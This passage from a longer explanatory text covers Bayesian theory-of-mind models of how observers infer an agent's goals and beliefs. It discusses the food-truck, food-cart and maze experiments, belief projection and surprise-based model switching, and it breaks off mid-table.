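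Once the agent has seen the red exit, its belief is correct, whatever it believed at the start. Stepping back is now right if it wants blue and wrong if it wants red, so the probability that it wants blue rises to 0.881. The observer adds the two "swapped" rows to get the probability that the agent began with the false belief, which rises to 0.79. This is lower than the probability that it wants blue because the agent may have known the arrangement from the start and taken its first step by mistake.

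A longer walk strengthens both conclusions. For the last section's walk of three steps left and three steps back, an observer who uses these four combinations assigns a probability of 0.998 to blue and 0.995 to the false starting belief.

That second figure depends on which beliefs the observer considers. The agent in that example did not know which exit was which, rather than having a false belief. Suppose the observer also considers this possibility for the shorter walk, and gives all six combinations of goal and belief equal priors. An agent that doesn't know is equally likely to step left or right. After the turn, the probability of blue is still 0.881, but the probability that the agent started with a false belief drops from 0.79 to 0.53, and the probability that it started out not knowing is 0.33.

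In this case, the agent's path gives the observer better evidence about the goal than about the belief. Baker and colleagues (2011) expected this to be common. For example, reaching for a glass directly shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

### When the observer is ignorant too

So far the observer has been able to see the true state of the world, S, but the model can also infer S when the observer cannot see it. If the student went behind the building, out of the observer's sight, and did not come back, the observer could conclude that a truck was there and that the student preferred it to the Korean one.

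In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, participants watched an agent's path through a building and had to work out where three food carts were. The carts were Afghan, Burmese and Colombian, and there was one in each of the north, west and east halls. Participants knew that the agent liked Afghan best and Colombian least, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The carts could be arranged in six ways, and the Afghan and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible worlds.

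Participants saw each path as a still picture. On one path, the agent can see the north hall from the start, but it checks the west hall before returning to eat in the north one. The north cart must be open, since the agent ate there, and it cannot be the Afghan cart, or the agent would not have looked elsewhere. If the west cart had been Colombian, the agent would have gone on to the east hall in search of Afghan food. The simplest explanation is that the Afghan cart is in the west and closed, the Burmese cart is in the north, and the Colombian cart is in the east, where neither the agent nor the observer has looked.

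The model makes this inference by calculating how probable the path would be in each of the 24 worlds, averaging over the agent's possible initial beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) instead sums over the possible states of the world to obtain a posterior for the agent's goal and beliefs.

The corridor works in the same way. Suppose the observer cannot see the colour of either exit, but knows that the agent wants the blue one and starts with no idea which is which. If the agent steps left, sees the exit there and turns back, the observer can assign a probability of 0.881 to the left exit being red.

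An observer can also be fairly sure what an agent believes while being unsure about the world itself. In Ying and colleagues' puzzle, a player looks for a key in closed boxes that the observer cannot see into. When the player walks past the other boxes to look in box 3, the observer can infer that the player expected to find a key there, without knowing where the key is. If box 3 is empty and the player then walks past box 2 to box 1, the player probably now thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold a key.

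### Why there is no endless regress

If an observer can reason about an agent's thoughts, the agent can presumably reason about the observer's, and so on without end. The food-truck model avoids this regress because the student's possible worlds contain trucks and parking spots but no other minds. His best plan doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks, so the observer can work it out before inferring his goals and beliefs.

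Baker and colleagues describe this in terms of interactive POMDPs, which extend POMDPs to agents that model one another at a series of levels. The student is at level 0 because he reasons only about the physical world, and the observer, who reasons about the student, is at level 1.

The 2011 model fits into a single Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example that does not fit into one. Zoe meets Ali in a bar and uses the bar's location to guess where he works. The next day she wants to meet him again, so she goes to a bar near where she thinks he works. To predict where Zoe will go, an observer needs a model of her plan that contains a model of her inference about Ali.

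An observer can reasonably stop at one level of reasoning when watching someone look for lunch. One level isn't enough when the person knows they are being watched and takes a few steps left to mislead the observer, because a level-0 agent has no reason to do that. Pöppel and Kopp cite research in which people usually used only one or two levels in some situations, though they were capable of six or seven.

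### Exits and walls

The student in the food-truck example knows every path and building on the campus and is unsure only about the trucks. *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2018) extended the approach to agents who may not know the layout either, using the four-exit mazes described earlier.

The goal belief covers the 24 possible arrangements of the exits. All start with the same probability, and the agent rules some out as exits come into view. If it sees that one exit is blue, 6 arrangements remain. Seeing a second exit leaves 2, and seeing a third leaves only 1.

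The same method does not work for the world belief. The mazes are 13 by 20 cells, and each cell could be open or a wall, so there are 2²⁶⁰ layouts (about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸). Many have no route to an exit, but removing them still leaves far too many to consider. Pöppel and Kopp also think it unlikely that people imagine many layouts when they walk through an unfamiliar maze.

The free-space assumption, which is common in robot navigation, replaces the list of possible maps. An agent who does not know the maze treats every unseen cell as open. If it also remembers everything it has seen, it has exactly one mental map at any moment, with the known walls in place and open floor everywhere else. The world belief then has only two possible values. Either the agent knows the true layout, or it knows only what it has seen and assumes the rest is open.

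An agent who makes this assumption heads straight for the exit until it meets a wall, then adds the wall to its map and works out a new route. One of Pöppel and Kopp's participants did much the same. This person, who could see the exit but not the walls, went directly towards it, ran into a wall, looked for a way round the lower side and then went round the top.

The observer can use such a detour as evidence. Suppose an agent can go right, towards the exit but into a dead end it cannot yet see, or left, along the only real route. With β = 1, a step to the right is about 7.4 times as probable if the agent does not know the maze as if it does. From a step to the right, the observer can infer that the agent probably does not know the layout, but not what layout it expects. An agent that has guessed from the shape of the building that there is a wall ahead fits neither case.

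The full model combines both beliefs with the goal to predict the agent's next action:

P(aₜ₊₁ | a₁, …, aₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | g, b, m) × P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) × P(b | a₁, …, aₜ) × P(m | a₁, …, aₜ)

Here a₁ to aₜ are the agent's actions so far, g is the goal, b is the goal belief and m is the world belief. The sum covers all 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 combinations of g, b and m. The first factor is the Boltzmann rule, which uses the distance, on the map in m, to where the agent believes exit g is, according to b. The other factors are the current probabilities of the goal and the two beliefs. Fixing b, m or both at their true values gives simpler models, including the true-belief model.

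The formula assumes that the next action depends on earlier actions only through the goal and the beliefs. It also assumes that the goal belief and the world belief are independent of each other. It treats the goal as independent of both, because it multiplies separate probabilities. Pöppel and Kopp note that the probabilities could be divided up in other ways.

An observer who treats an agent's goal and its belief about where the goals are as independent loses information that the food-truck model keeps. After one step left in the corridor, the agent probably either wants the red exit and knows where it is, or wants the blue exit and mistakenly believes the exits are swapped. In both cases, another step left is likely if the left exit is still out of view, and an observer who tracks the combinations of goal and belief gives that step a probability of 0.79. But each goal and each belief still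 has a probability of 0.5 when considered separately, so an observer who multiplies these gives the four combinations equal weight again and predicts a step left with a probability of only 0.5.

In the maze model, Pöppel and Kopp use the agent's actions to update the goal and the world belief, but they update the goal belief only when an exit comes into view. A walk in the wrong direction is therefore never evidence that the agent had the exits mixed up. For the short corridor walk, this rule gives the same probability for blue, 0.881, but the observer learns nothing about whether the agent began with a false belief.

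The two models also differ in how they represent an agent who is unsure. In the food-truck model, the student weighs the possible worlds and chooses a plan that suits his uncertainty. In the maze formula, each term describes an agent who is sure of one arrangement, and the sum averages over these agents. Suppose an agent is looking for red, with one unidentified exit two steps to the left and three others at least ten steps to the right. Red is on the right in three quarters of the arrangements, so with β = 1 the formula predicts a step right with a probability of 0.69. A person who planned the search would probably try the left exit first, since a wrong guess would add only four steps. The participants who had to search for their exit tended to go to the nearest unexplored one next.

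## How closely do the models match people's judgements?

The food-truck model gives a number for each conclusion an observer might draw about the student, so scientists can compare these numbers with people's ratings. Baker and colleagues did this in two experiments in 2017. In the food-truck experiment, observers saw more than the agent did and rated its beliefs and desires. In the food-cart experiment, they saw less than the agent did and had to infer from its movements what it had seen.

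### The food-truck films

Baker and colleagues made the films by varying which trucks were on campus, how the building blocked the way, where the student started and which route he took. This gave 78 usable films. They analysed 73, leaving out the five in which the student took the longer way round.

The researchers recruited 17 people from a pool of research volunteers at MIT and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. After each film, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers renamed the student and shuffled the truck labels for each film so that participants would not carry conclusions over between films.

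The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the average ratings that the predictions account for, about 83 per cent for desires and 61 per cent for beliefs.

The figure for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the 73 films fall into only seven types. The student goes straight to the near truck, looks behind the building as the film ends, looks and comes back, or looks and continues to the far truck. The first three can happen whether the far spot is occupied or empty, but the last can happen only if a truck is there. Films of the same type differ only in layout details.

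The details that differed between films of the same kind had almost no effect on how much people thought the student liked each truck. They changed the model's predictions a little, but not in a way that matched people's ratings. With the kind of story held constant, the correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.07, and its 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. Averaging the model's predictions over all the films of a kind, which removes these details, raised the overall correlation from 0.91 to 0.95. The model therefore explains why desire ratings differ from one kind of story to another, but not why they differ between films of the same kind.

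This gap matters because the model depends on a trade-off between distance and desire. Passing the Korean truck to check a spot 16 steps away should be evidence of a stronger preference, or a firmer belief, than checking one 8 steps away. The desire ratings provide no evidence that people made such fine distinctions. An observer who noticed only that the student looked behind the building and came back could have given similar ratings.

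The belief ratings are better evidence for the model's details. They changed with the layout, and the model predicted some of the change, with a correlation of 0.28 when the kind of story was held constant. The correlation rose to 0.88 when Baker and colleagues combined the prediction for each film with the average prediction for its kind of story. This means that people's ratings of the student's beliefs changed less with the layout than the model predicted.

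The model also reproduced some small differences in people's judgements. In one kind of film, the student pauses on seeing the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and the film ends there. People took the pause as weak evidence that he had hoped for something else. When the far spot was empty, the same pause did not lead them to favour either of the missing trucks. The model made the same distinction, although Baker and colleagues had not written any rule about pauses and empty spots into it.

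### Finding the hidden carts

The food-cart experiment used the building with three halls and 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They lost 24 participants to a server error and analysed the answers of the other 176.

Participants saw 19 pictures of paths. Nine showed a complete path, seven showed a path that stopped partway, and three were introductory examples in which every cart was open. For each picture, they rated how likely each of the six cart arrangements was, from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). The model's correlation with the 114 average ratings was 0.91, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.86 to 0.94.

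Some of the paths illustrate this agreement. When the agent went straight into the north hall, both the participants and the model inferred that it had found the Afghan cart open there, but not where the other two carts were. When the agent looked into the north hall but ate in the west one, both inferred that the Afghan cart was probably in the west. Both also left some probability that it was in the north and closed, in which case the agent had settled for Burmese food.

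On the longest path, the agent looked north, then west, then east, and went back to the west. People were less certain about this path than about some shorter ones because closed carts could explain the reversals in several ways, although observers usually learn more from a longer path. The model's probabilities were spread out in the same way. People could also reach a conclusion before the path ended. Once the agent had turned away from both the north and west halls, its final steps into the east hall hardly changed their ratings.

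This result is more persuasive than one from another set of food-truck films would have been, because Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for this task. However, the instructions did help participants to reason in line with the model's assumptions, since they included the agent's order of preference and the fact that it would always search until it found the best open cart.

The observers in this experiment also had no knowledge of the carts that they could wrongly attribute to the agent, so egocentric projection could not distort their answers. In the food-truck films it could, because observers saw the far spot before the student did.

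### Three simpler models

To find out which parts of the model were necessary, Baker and colleagues compared it with the true-belief model and two others. The cost-free model keeps the agent's beliefs but assumes that walking takes no effort. The motion-cue model predicts ratings directly from the agent's movements, without inferring any mental states. All the correlations below come from cross-validation, in which the researchers fit a model to some of the scenarios and test it on the rest.

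| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True beliefs only | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Cost-free actions | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model was bound to fail on beliefs, since it cannot represent a student who expects a truck that is not there. Its weaker result on desires is more informative. In the walk past the Korean truck, a student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to act on a taste for Mexican food, so his path gives the model no evidence about that taste. People, however, rated Mexican as his favourite. An observer who misjudges the student's beliefs will therefore also misjudge some of his desires.

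A similar thing happens in the cost-free model, which assumes that walking takes no effort. In the earlier example, the student needed to believe there was at least a one-third chance of finding the Mexican truck before it was worth walking on to check. In the cost-free model, any chance above zero is enough, so his going to look is compatible with almost any belief. This is why the model's correlation with the belief ratings was only 0.10. In the cart experiment, an effortless detour to the west hall is likewise poor evidence that the agent disliked what it saw in the north.

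The true-belief model also fit best with very different values of β for the trucks and the carts. The best value was 9.0 for the trucks, which describes a very reliable agent, and 0.25 for the carts, which describes one that moves almost at random. This is probably because an agent who knew where every cart was would never search, so the model can only account for searching as noise. The full model's best values were much closer together, at 2.5 and 1.5.

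The cart experiment used only 19 pictures, so its estimates of how well the alternative models matched people's judgements were imprecise. The true-belief model's interval ran from 0.24 to 0.83, and the motion-cue model's from 0.10 to 0.83. Still, every alternative's interval was entirely below the full model's.

### Could people be using motion cues?

The motion-cue model predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, scoring 0.77 (interval 0.69 to 0.83) against 0.78 (0.72 to 0.85). It used only a weighted sum of how far the student moved towards the place in question and how far towards the alternative, plus a constant for how highly people tended to rate each option.

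The belief ratings alone are not good evidence that people were reasoning about the student's mind. They might have used a rule of thumb such as "he walked round the building, so he thought a truck was there". This is a difficulty for a theory whose main advance over earlier models was to represent beliefs.

Baker and colleagues give several arguments against explaining people's judgements by motion cues. The motion-cue model's belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, so they missed the finer differences in people's ratings. This lowers the correlation only slightly if the clusters are in the right order. The model was also the worst of the four at predicting desire ratings, even though the same people rated both beliefs and desires after watching the same films. Explaining the ratings by cues would require one account of how people judge beliefs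 and another of how they judge desires.

The cart experiment is stronger evidence. When the agent looked west and then returned to eat in the north hall, people concluded that its favourite cart was in the west but was closed. A rule that treats approaching something as a sign of liking it would place the favourite in the north, where the agent ended up.

The motion-cue model also needed 48 new weights for the new task, in place of the original ten, which is a lot to estimate from 19 pictures. But a shortage of data does not seem to explain its poor score, because it reached only 0.66 even when Baker and colleagues fitted it to all the ratings, with none held back for testing.

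These results count against only one simple set of cues, and the researchers who chose it favoured a different theory. A richer set might do better, and people in the cart experiment may still have used cues for the easier question about the student's beliefs. The case for the full model is that it handled all three kinds of judgement with the same assumptions about how agents see, think and plan.

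### Rating statements about belief

Participants in these experiments could only rate a short list of trucks or arrangements. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, had people rate ordinary sentences about beliefs instead. Participants watched a player trying to reach one of four gems in a maze. Some of the gems were behind locked doors, and keys of the right colour might be hidden in boxes. At several points, participants ticked the gems they thought the player was probably after and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

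One hundred people each rated nine of 18 mazes, and each maze had two statements. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about belief. For example, if the player needed a blue key and walked past box 1, both people and the model rated it very unlikely that the player believed box 1 held a blue key.

A simpler model assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem, with no detours for keys. It scored only 0.17 for goals and, in its two versions, 0.04 and 0.19 for beliefs. Distance to the goal had worked quite well as a cue in the open mazes used in 2009, but it is of little use when the player must first walk away from a gem to reach it.

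The match of 0.92 depended on an unusual choice of starting probabilities. If each box is equally likely to be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue key, the statement that box 1 holds a red key starts with a probability of 1/3. The statement that box 1 or box 2 holds a red key starts at 5/9, because it can be true in more ways. If the player's steps are twice as likely when a statement is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule raises these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.71.

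The participants did not seem to take this difference into account. They rated statements more as if each began at 0.5, in which case the same evidence would raise both to 0.67. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.92 when every statement started at 0.5, and 0.86 when the starting value came from the number of ways the statement could be true. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is not orthodox Bayesian reasoning, and suggest that people are willing to say someone believes something only when they have seen evidence for that belief.

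People's ratings may measure how strongly the path supports a belief rather than how probable they think the belief is. These can differ, so a high correlation with the model does not by itself confirm that people's judgements are posterior probabilities.

The experiment also avoided the hardest part of attributing beliefs, because the model assumed that the player knew what was in every box. The player could therefore never be wrong, and inferring the player's beliefs was the same as inferring where the keys were. The researchers removed this assumption in their study of epistemic language, or language about what people know and believe. In the version of the study that Ying and colleagues published in 2025, participants also rated claims that the player was uncertain, thought one thing likelier than another, or believed something false. The model again correlated strongly with the ratings,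 and more strongly than versions of the model with parts removed.

### Judging how much someone knows

Observers can sometimes tell that a person knows something without knowing what it is. Someone who arrives on an island and sets off at once, ignoring a map on the beach, probably knows where the treasure is. An observer unfamiliar with the island could conclude this without knowing where the treasure is buried.

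In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 adults an explorer deciding whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. Participants judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained.

People who know little often ignore information that is too hard to get, and knowledgeable people often check what they already know if checking is easy. Not fetching a map from the other side of the island is therefore weak evidence that an explorer is knowledgeable. Ignoring a map right beside the path is stronger evidence, though the explorer may know little and expect the map to be useless. An explorer who goes a long way to fetch the map probably knows little and expects to learn a lot from it.

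In the model, the explorer weighs the information to be gained against the cost of getting it. The model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 0.93). The food-truck model lacks explicit goals of finding something out, which Baker and colleagues list as a direction for future work. The treasure-map study suggests that observers reason about such goals, though it tested a single choice with a known cost, which is much simpler than a search through a building.

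*People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge* reports two experiments. In one, participants used an agent's actions to judge how much it knew. In the other, they also judged how much it thought it could learn. Participants could not work out exactly what the agent knew, because its behaviour was always compatible with several states of knowledge. Their graded judgements still followed those of a model in which agents value gaining information.

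A POMDP observer can represent this kind of judgement by assigning a high probability to the agent being nearly certain of something, while spreading its own probability evenly over the things the agent might believe. The food-truck and food-cart experiments didn't collect such judgements, because each rating was about a particular truck or arrangement.

### What a correlation with average ratings can show

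Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations between a model's predictions and a group's average ratings. Averaging removes differences between people, so a model can match the average ratings much better than it matches any one person's.

A model that correlates at 0.91 with people's average ratings may predict an individual observer's ratings much less well, because averaging cancels out much of the random variation in individual ratings. For example, if each person's ratings were a shared pattern plus an equal amount of random variation of their own, a model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate at 0.71 with one person's ratings and at 0.97 with the average of 16 people's ratings.

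Averages can also create graded judgements that nobody made. If 10 of 16 observers were certain that the student expected the Mexican truck and the other 6 were certain that he expected an empty spot, their average probability for the Mexican truck would be 0.625. A Bayesian observer might well give the same probability, but every person in the group would have ignored the uncertainty.

The published food-truck data contain only averages, as Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) note in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, so they cannot show how much of this happened. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds, not mental states* accepts that the model works well in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires, but argues that to explain why observers' inferences differ, the model must also include how each observer represents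 the particular mind they are watching.

Another limitation is that Baker and colleagues constructed the paths and removed the five food-truck films that a rational agent could not have produced. For the cart experiment, they generated paths by assuming that the agent enters a hall the first time to explore it and returns only to eat there. Real people behave less consistently because they forget things and change their minds. The correlations therefore show how observers judge agents that behave roughly as the model assumes, but not necessarily how they judge real people.

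The researchers also chose β to fit the ratings that the model was meant to explain. This is less of a concern because they used cross-validation. They split the scenarios at random 100,000 times, each time choosing β using one part and scoring the model on the other, and reported the median correlation. With so little to adjust, the model could not have been fitted to each rating separately. But both parts of each split contained ratings by the same people of the same few kinds of scenario, so this cannot show that the model would work on a different kind.

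Researchers had also built each earlier model by hand for a particular setting, which gave them many chances to choose convenient assumptions. Ying and colleagues tried to reduce this freedom. They gave an AI model the participants' instructions, plus a few details about the grid and the possible actions, and had it write a description of the agent and its surroundings. A separate program then used that description to do Bayesian inverse planning. They tested this system on all 78 food-truck films, including the five the 2017 analysis had left out.

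A system that combines an AI-written description of the task with Bayesian calculation matched average human judgements better than AI models that answered the questions directly. It also outperformed a version in which the AI wrote the same description but estimated the answers without Bayesian calculation. The good fit of inverse planning therefore does not depend entirely on a scientist tailoring the model to each task, although the AI received a tutorial and a worked example.

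A more basic objection is that nobody watching a student look for lunch could weigh hundreds of combinations of tastes and beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that their theory concerns what observers compute, not how they compute it, which the vision scientist David Marr called the computational and algorithmic levels of explanation. Baker and colleagues also took shortcuts in their own program, because exact planning in a POMDP is generally impractical.

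The reply answers the objection, but it also limits what the correlations can show about how people reach their judgements. If any procedure that produces the right ratings is acceptable, people might use learned cues in familiar situations and reason about the agent's plans only when the cues fail. Baker and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn to produce quick approximations of the model's answers from visual input. It is hard to tell from ratings collected at the end of a film whether people use such shortcuts or reason about the agent's plans every time.

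The questions may have made people more careful than usual. Participants had to rate every truck, every possible occupant of the far spot, or all six arrangements of the carts, so the experimenters had already listed the possibilities. In the food-truck films, the display also shaded whatever the student could not see, and the experimenters asked directly what he had believed. All of this reminded observers that his knowledge differed from theirs. By contrast, observers who watched walkers in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes mostly answered as if the walkers knew which exit was which. The true-belief model described their answers best, although it had failed completely on the food-truck beliefs.

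## How is projection of the observer's own beliefs modelled?

Observers who treat a searching walker as if the walker knew the exits have less to work out. Where the full models average their predictions over every combination of goal and belief, an observer who projects considers only one belief, bₒ, which is the observer's own:

P(aₜ₊₁ | a₁, …, aₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | g, bₒ) × P(g | a₁, …, aₜ)

The sum now covers only the possible goals, g. Pöppel and Kopp (2018) described this kind of simplification as putting all the probability on a single belief. If that belief includes the colour of every exit, the agent has nothing to learn by looking, so the observer also doesn't need to calculate what the agent sees.

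What remains is the arithmetic of the 2009 models, applied to an agent who may not know the map.

### When the observer is wrong or unsure

Pöppel and Kopp's observers could see what lay behind every exit, so their own beliefs were true. Attributing those beliefs to the agent therefore gives the same predictions as assuming the agent knows the truth, so the true-belief model can represent an observer who projects their own beliefs onto the agent.

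The two assumptions lead to different inferences if the observer is mistaken. Suppose the observer has the corridor's exits the wrong way round, and the agent steps left, towards the real red exit. With β = 1, an observer who projects assigns a probability of 0.881 to the agent wanting blue. The true-belief model assigns the same probability to the agent wanting red.

The projection and true-belief models also differ when the observer is unsure. Suppose the observer knows that the agent wants blue but not which exit is blue. An observer who projects assumes that the agent doesn't know either, and so learns nothing about the exits from a step left. In the true-belief model the agent does know, so a step left raises the probability that the left exit is blue to 0.881. In the true-belief model that Baker and colleagues tested on the food carts, the agent likewise had knowledge that the observers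 lacked, so the model's poor fit in that experiment is not evidence against projection.

Experimenters can detect projection by varying what observers know while keeping the agent's belief the same. In *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018), participants read about someone who put a ball in one of four containers and went outside. A sibling then moved the ball and rearranged the containers. Some participants learned which container now held the ball, and others learned only that it was in a different container from before. All participants divided 100 per cent among the containers according to how likely the ball's owner was to look in each.

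In the first experiment, participants who knew where the ball was gave its container 35.6 per cent on average, compared with 25.1 per cent among those who did not know. These figures exclude a version with a dog, which might have smelled the ball. The owner's belief was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the participants knew.

Projection was far from complete. If someone projecting completely would give the ball's container 100 per cent, these averages are equally consistent with about one person in seven projecting completely and with everyone giving their own knowledge a weight of about 0.14. In the true-belief model, that weight is 1. Even partial projection is not always found. Farrar and Ostojić report that another team found a significant effect in only three of seven runs of a similar task.

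### Three simplified maze models

The full model represents the agent's goal belief and world belief separately, so an observer can project their own beliefs about the maze's exits, its layout or both onto the agent. Pöppel and Kopp built three simpler models by fixing the agent's beliefs in different ways.

| Model | What the agent believes about the exits | What the agent believes about the walls | Combinations with four goals |
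| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Any of 24 arrangements | True layout, or open floor wherever it has not looked | 192 |
| True World and Goal | True arrangement | True layout | 4 |
| True World | Any of 24 arrangements | True layout | 96 |
| True Goal | True arrangement | Open floor wherever it has not looked | 4 |

In the true-belief model, called True World and Goal, the observer projects all of their own beliefs onto the agent. In the uncertain-belief model, called True World, the observer still projects their beliefs about the layout.

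The True Goal model describes an agent who can see a distant exit but not the walls in between. Pöppel and Kopp first included both possible world beliefs, giving eight combinations, then cut these to four by assuming that the agent does not know the layout. The observer can see the walls, so this fixed world belief is not the observer's own. Fixing any belief reduces computation, but it counts as projection only if the belief comes from the observer.

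None of the three simplified models fits an agent who knows neither the exits nor the walls.

### A fixed belief and a strong prior

In the short corridor walk, the agent takes one step left, sees the red exit and takes one step back. After the first step, an observer who projects their own beliefs onto the agent assigns a probability of 0.881 to red being the goal. After the second step, this observer considers red and blue equally likely, while an observer who initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be right or wrong about the exits assigns 0.881 to blue.

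Most people in a building know their way around, so an observer between these two could start with a probability of 0.9 that the agent knows which exit is which and 0.1 that the agent has them swapped. The table shows each observer's probability that the agent wants the blue exit. The last column is for the longer walk of three steps left and three back, in which the agent sees the red exit only at the turn.

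| What the observer assumes at the start | After one step left | After one step left and one back | After three steps left and three back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent certainly knows the exits | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent knows them with probability 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.642 | 0.979 |
| The agent is equally likely to be right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.998 |

The observer with the 0.9 prior begins much like the one who projects, assigning red a probability of 0.805 after the first step. That step leaves the probability of a false belief at 0.10, because an agent with either belief might have wanted either exit. The probability of a false belief rises to 0.295 after the step back and to 0.957 after the longer walk.

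The agent's behaviour can correct a strong prior but not one held with certainty, because an explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Even an observer who was 99 per cent sure that the agent knew the exits would assign blue a probability of 0.835 after the longer walk. An observer who was 100 per cent sure would never conclude that the agent had been mistaken, however many times it walked to the red exit and back.

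### An observer with one guess at a time

The projecting observer described so far keeps a probability for every exit. Pöppel and Kopp also modelled an observer who keeps a single guess until the path is evidence against it.

Before the agent moves, this observer guesses one exit at random, choosing nearer exits more often. The probability of guessing an exit at distance d is proportional to exp(−β × d). After each step, the observer works out how probable that step would be if the agent wanted the guessed exit and knew where it was, and keeps the guess with that probability. Otherwise the observer drops it and guesses again, measuring distances from the agent's new position and leaving out exits already dropped. After dropping every exit, the observer considers them all again.

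The projection is in the words "and knew where it was". The observer never considers an agent who is searching.

Such an observer always has a definite answer, but the answer can differ from one observer to the next. Pöppel and Kopp ran the procedure 100 times and used the share of runs that ended on each exit as the model's prediction.

In the corridor with β = 1, about 88 of 100 sampling observers would name red after the step left. After the step back, about 69 would name blue, although the true-belief model is then evenly split. A sampling observer remembers only its current guess and the ones it has dropped, so the latest step counts for more than the earlier ones. Most of the observers who held red drop it when the agent turns back, and they switch to blue without supposing that the agent was mistaken.

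The preference for near exits matters when two destinations lie in the same direction. If a green exit is two steps beyond the red one, the true-belief model with equal priors assigns red and green a probability of 0.47 each after one step to the left. Among sampling observers, about 78 in 100 would name red and 13 would name green.

This procedure also discards some correct guesses. When an exit is diagonally ahead on an open floor and β = 1, each of the two best steps has a probability of only 0.44, so an observer who had correctly guessed that exit would abandon the guess more than half the time after seeing one of those steps.

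### Favouring near exits through β

Another way to represent a preference for near exits is to let β fall with distance. Pöppel and Kopp replaced the constant with

β(d) = α × exp(−γ × d)

where d is the number of cells across plus the number of cells up or down between the agent and the exit, ignoring walls. The constant α sets β at the exit itself, and γ sets how fast it falls. For the true-belief model they settled on α = 2.5 and γ = 0.125, which halves β about every 5.5 cells.

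Suppose one exit is 4 steps to the left and another is 20 steps to the left. A step left brings the agent closer to both, so with a constant β it doesn't help an observer tell which exit the agent wants. With the changing β, an agent steps left with probability 0.95 if it wants the near exit and 0.60 if it wants the far one. After three steps left, an observer with equal priors assigns a probability of 0.80 to the near exit being the goal.

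The same rule makes the observer quickly stop believing that the agent wants a near exit when the agent steps away from it. An agent that wants the near exit steps away from it with a probability of 0.05, while an agent that wants the far exit steps away from that exit with a probability of 0.40. As the agent wanders past a series of exits, the observer therefore tends to take each one in turn to be the goal.

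Pöppel and Kopp introduced this formula to reproduce a bias in observers, and they warn that it may make the model worse at matching observers who reason more thoroughly. They do not propose that people walk carelessly when their destination is far away and become careful as they approach, which is what the formula would mean if β described the agent. The formula also does not depend on what the agent knows, so an observer could favour near exits without projecting their own beliefs, or vice versa.

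*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) makes a similar change to a Bayesian observer, so that it favours plans that are easy to predict. This observer matched people's judgements better than full inverse planning did, and it stayed accurate as tasks became more complex, while full inverse planning became less accurate. Some departures from the standard model therefore concern which goals and plans observers think of, and a scientist who looked only for projection would miss them.

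### Projecting until the agent does something surprising

Neither the sampling observer nor the changing β allows an observer to stop projecting. The switching model of Pöppel and Kopp does. It starts by "projecting the observer's true belief onto the agent" and changes its assumption if the agent's steps become too hard to explain:

1. Start with the simplest model, True World and Goal.
2. After each step, measure how surprising it was under the current model and add the result to a running total.
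3. If the total exceeds a threshold, score the whole path so far with all three simplified models and adopt the one that explains it best, which may be the current one.
4. Raise the threshold by 50 per cent and continue.

The rising threshold stops the observer from reconsidering constantly when the agent behaves erratically. Pöppel and Kopp based the procedure on the psychological finding that surprising events lead people to revise their beliefs.

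They tried two measures of surprise. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the step:

S₁ = −ln P(a)

A step predicted at 0.881 adds 0.13, and a step predicted at 0.119 adds 2.13. The second measure compares the step with the most probable one available, whose probability is Pₘₐₓ:

S₂ = ln(1 + Pₘₐₓ − P(a))

Here the most probable step adds nothing, and a step with a predicted probability of 0.119, when the alternative had 0.881, adds 0.57. Neither measure can be negative, so the total never falls, even if the agent behaves sensibly afterwards.

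The longer corridor walk shows how a switch happens. The next table compares the true-belief model with the uncertain-belief model, using S₁ with β = 1. The uncertain-belief model cannot predict any of the first three steps, but it treats the agent as informed once the agent has seen the red exit.

| Step | Probability under the true-belief model | Surprise added | Running total | Running total under the uncertain-belief model |
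| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, left | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2, left | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 3, left | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 2.08 |
| 4, right | 0.12 | 2.11 | 3.18 | 2.77 |
| 5, right | 0.13 | 2.02 | 5.20 | 3.01 |
| 6, right | 0.21 | 1.56 | 6.76 | 3.15 |

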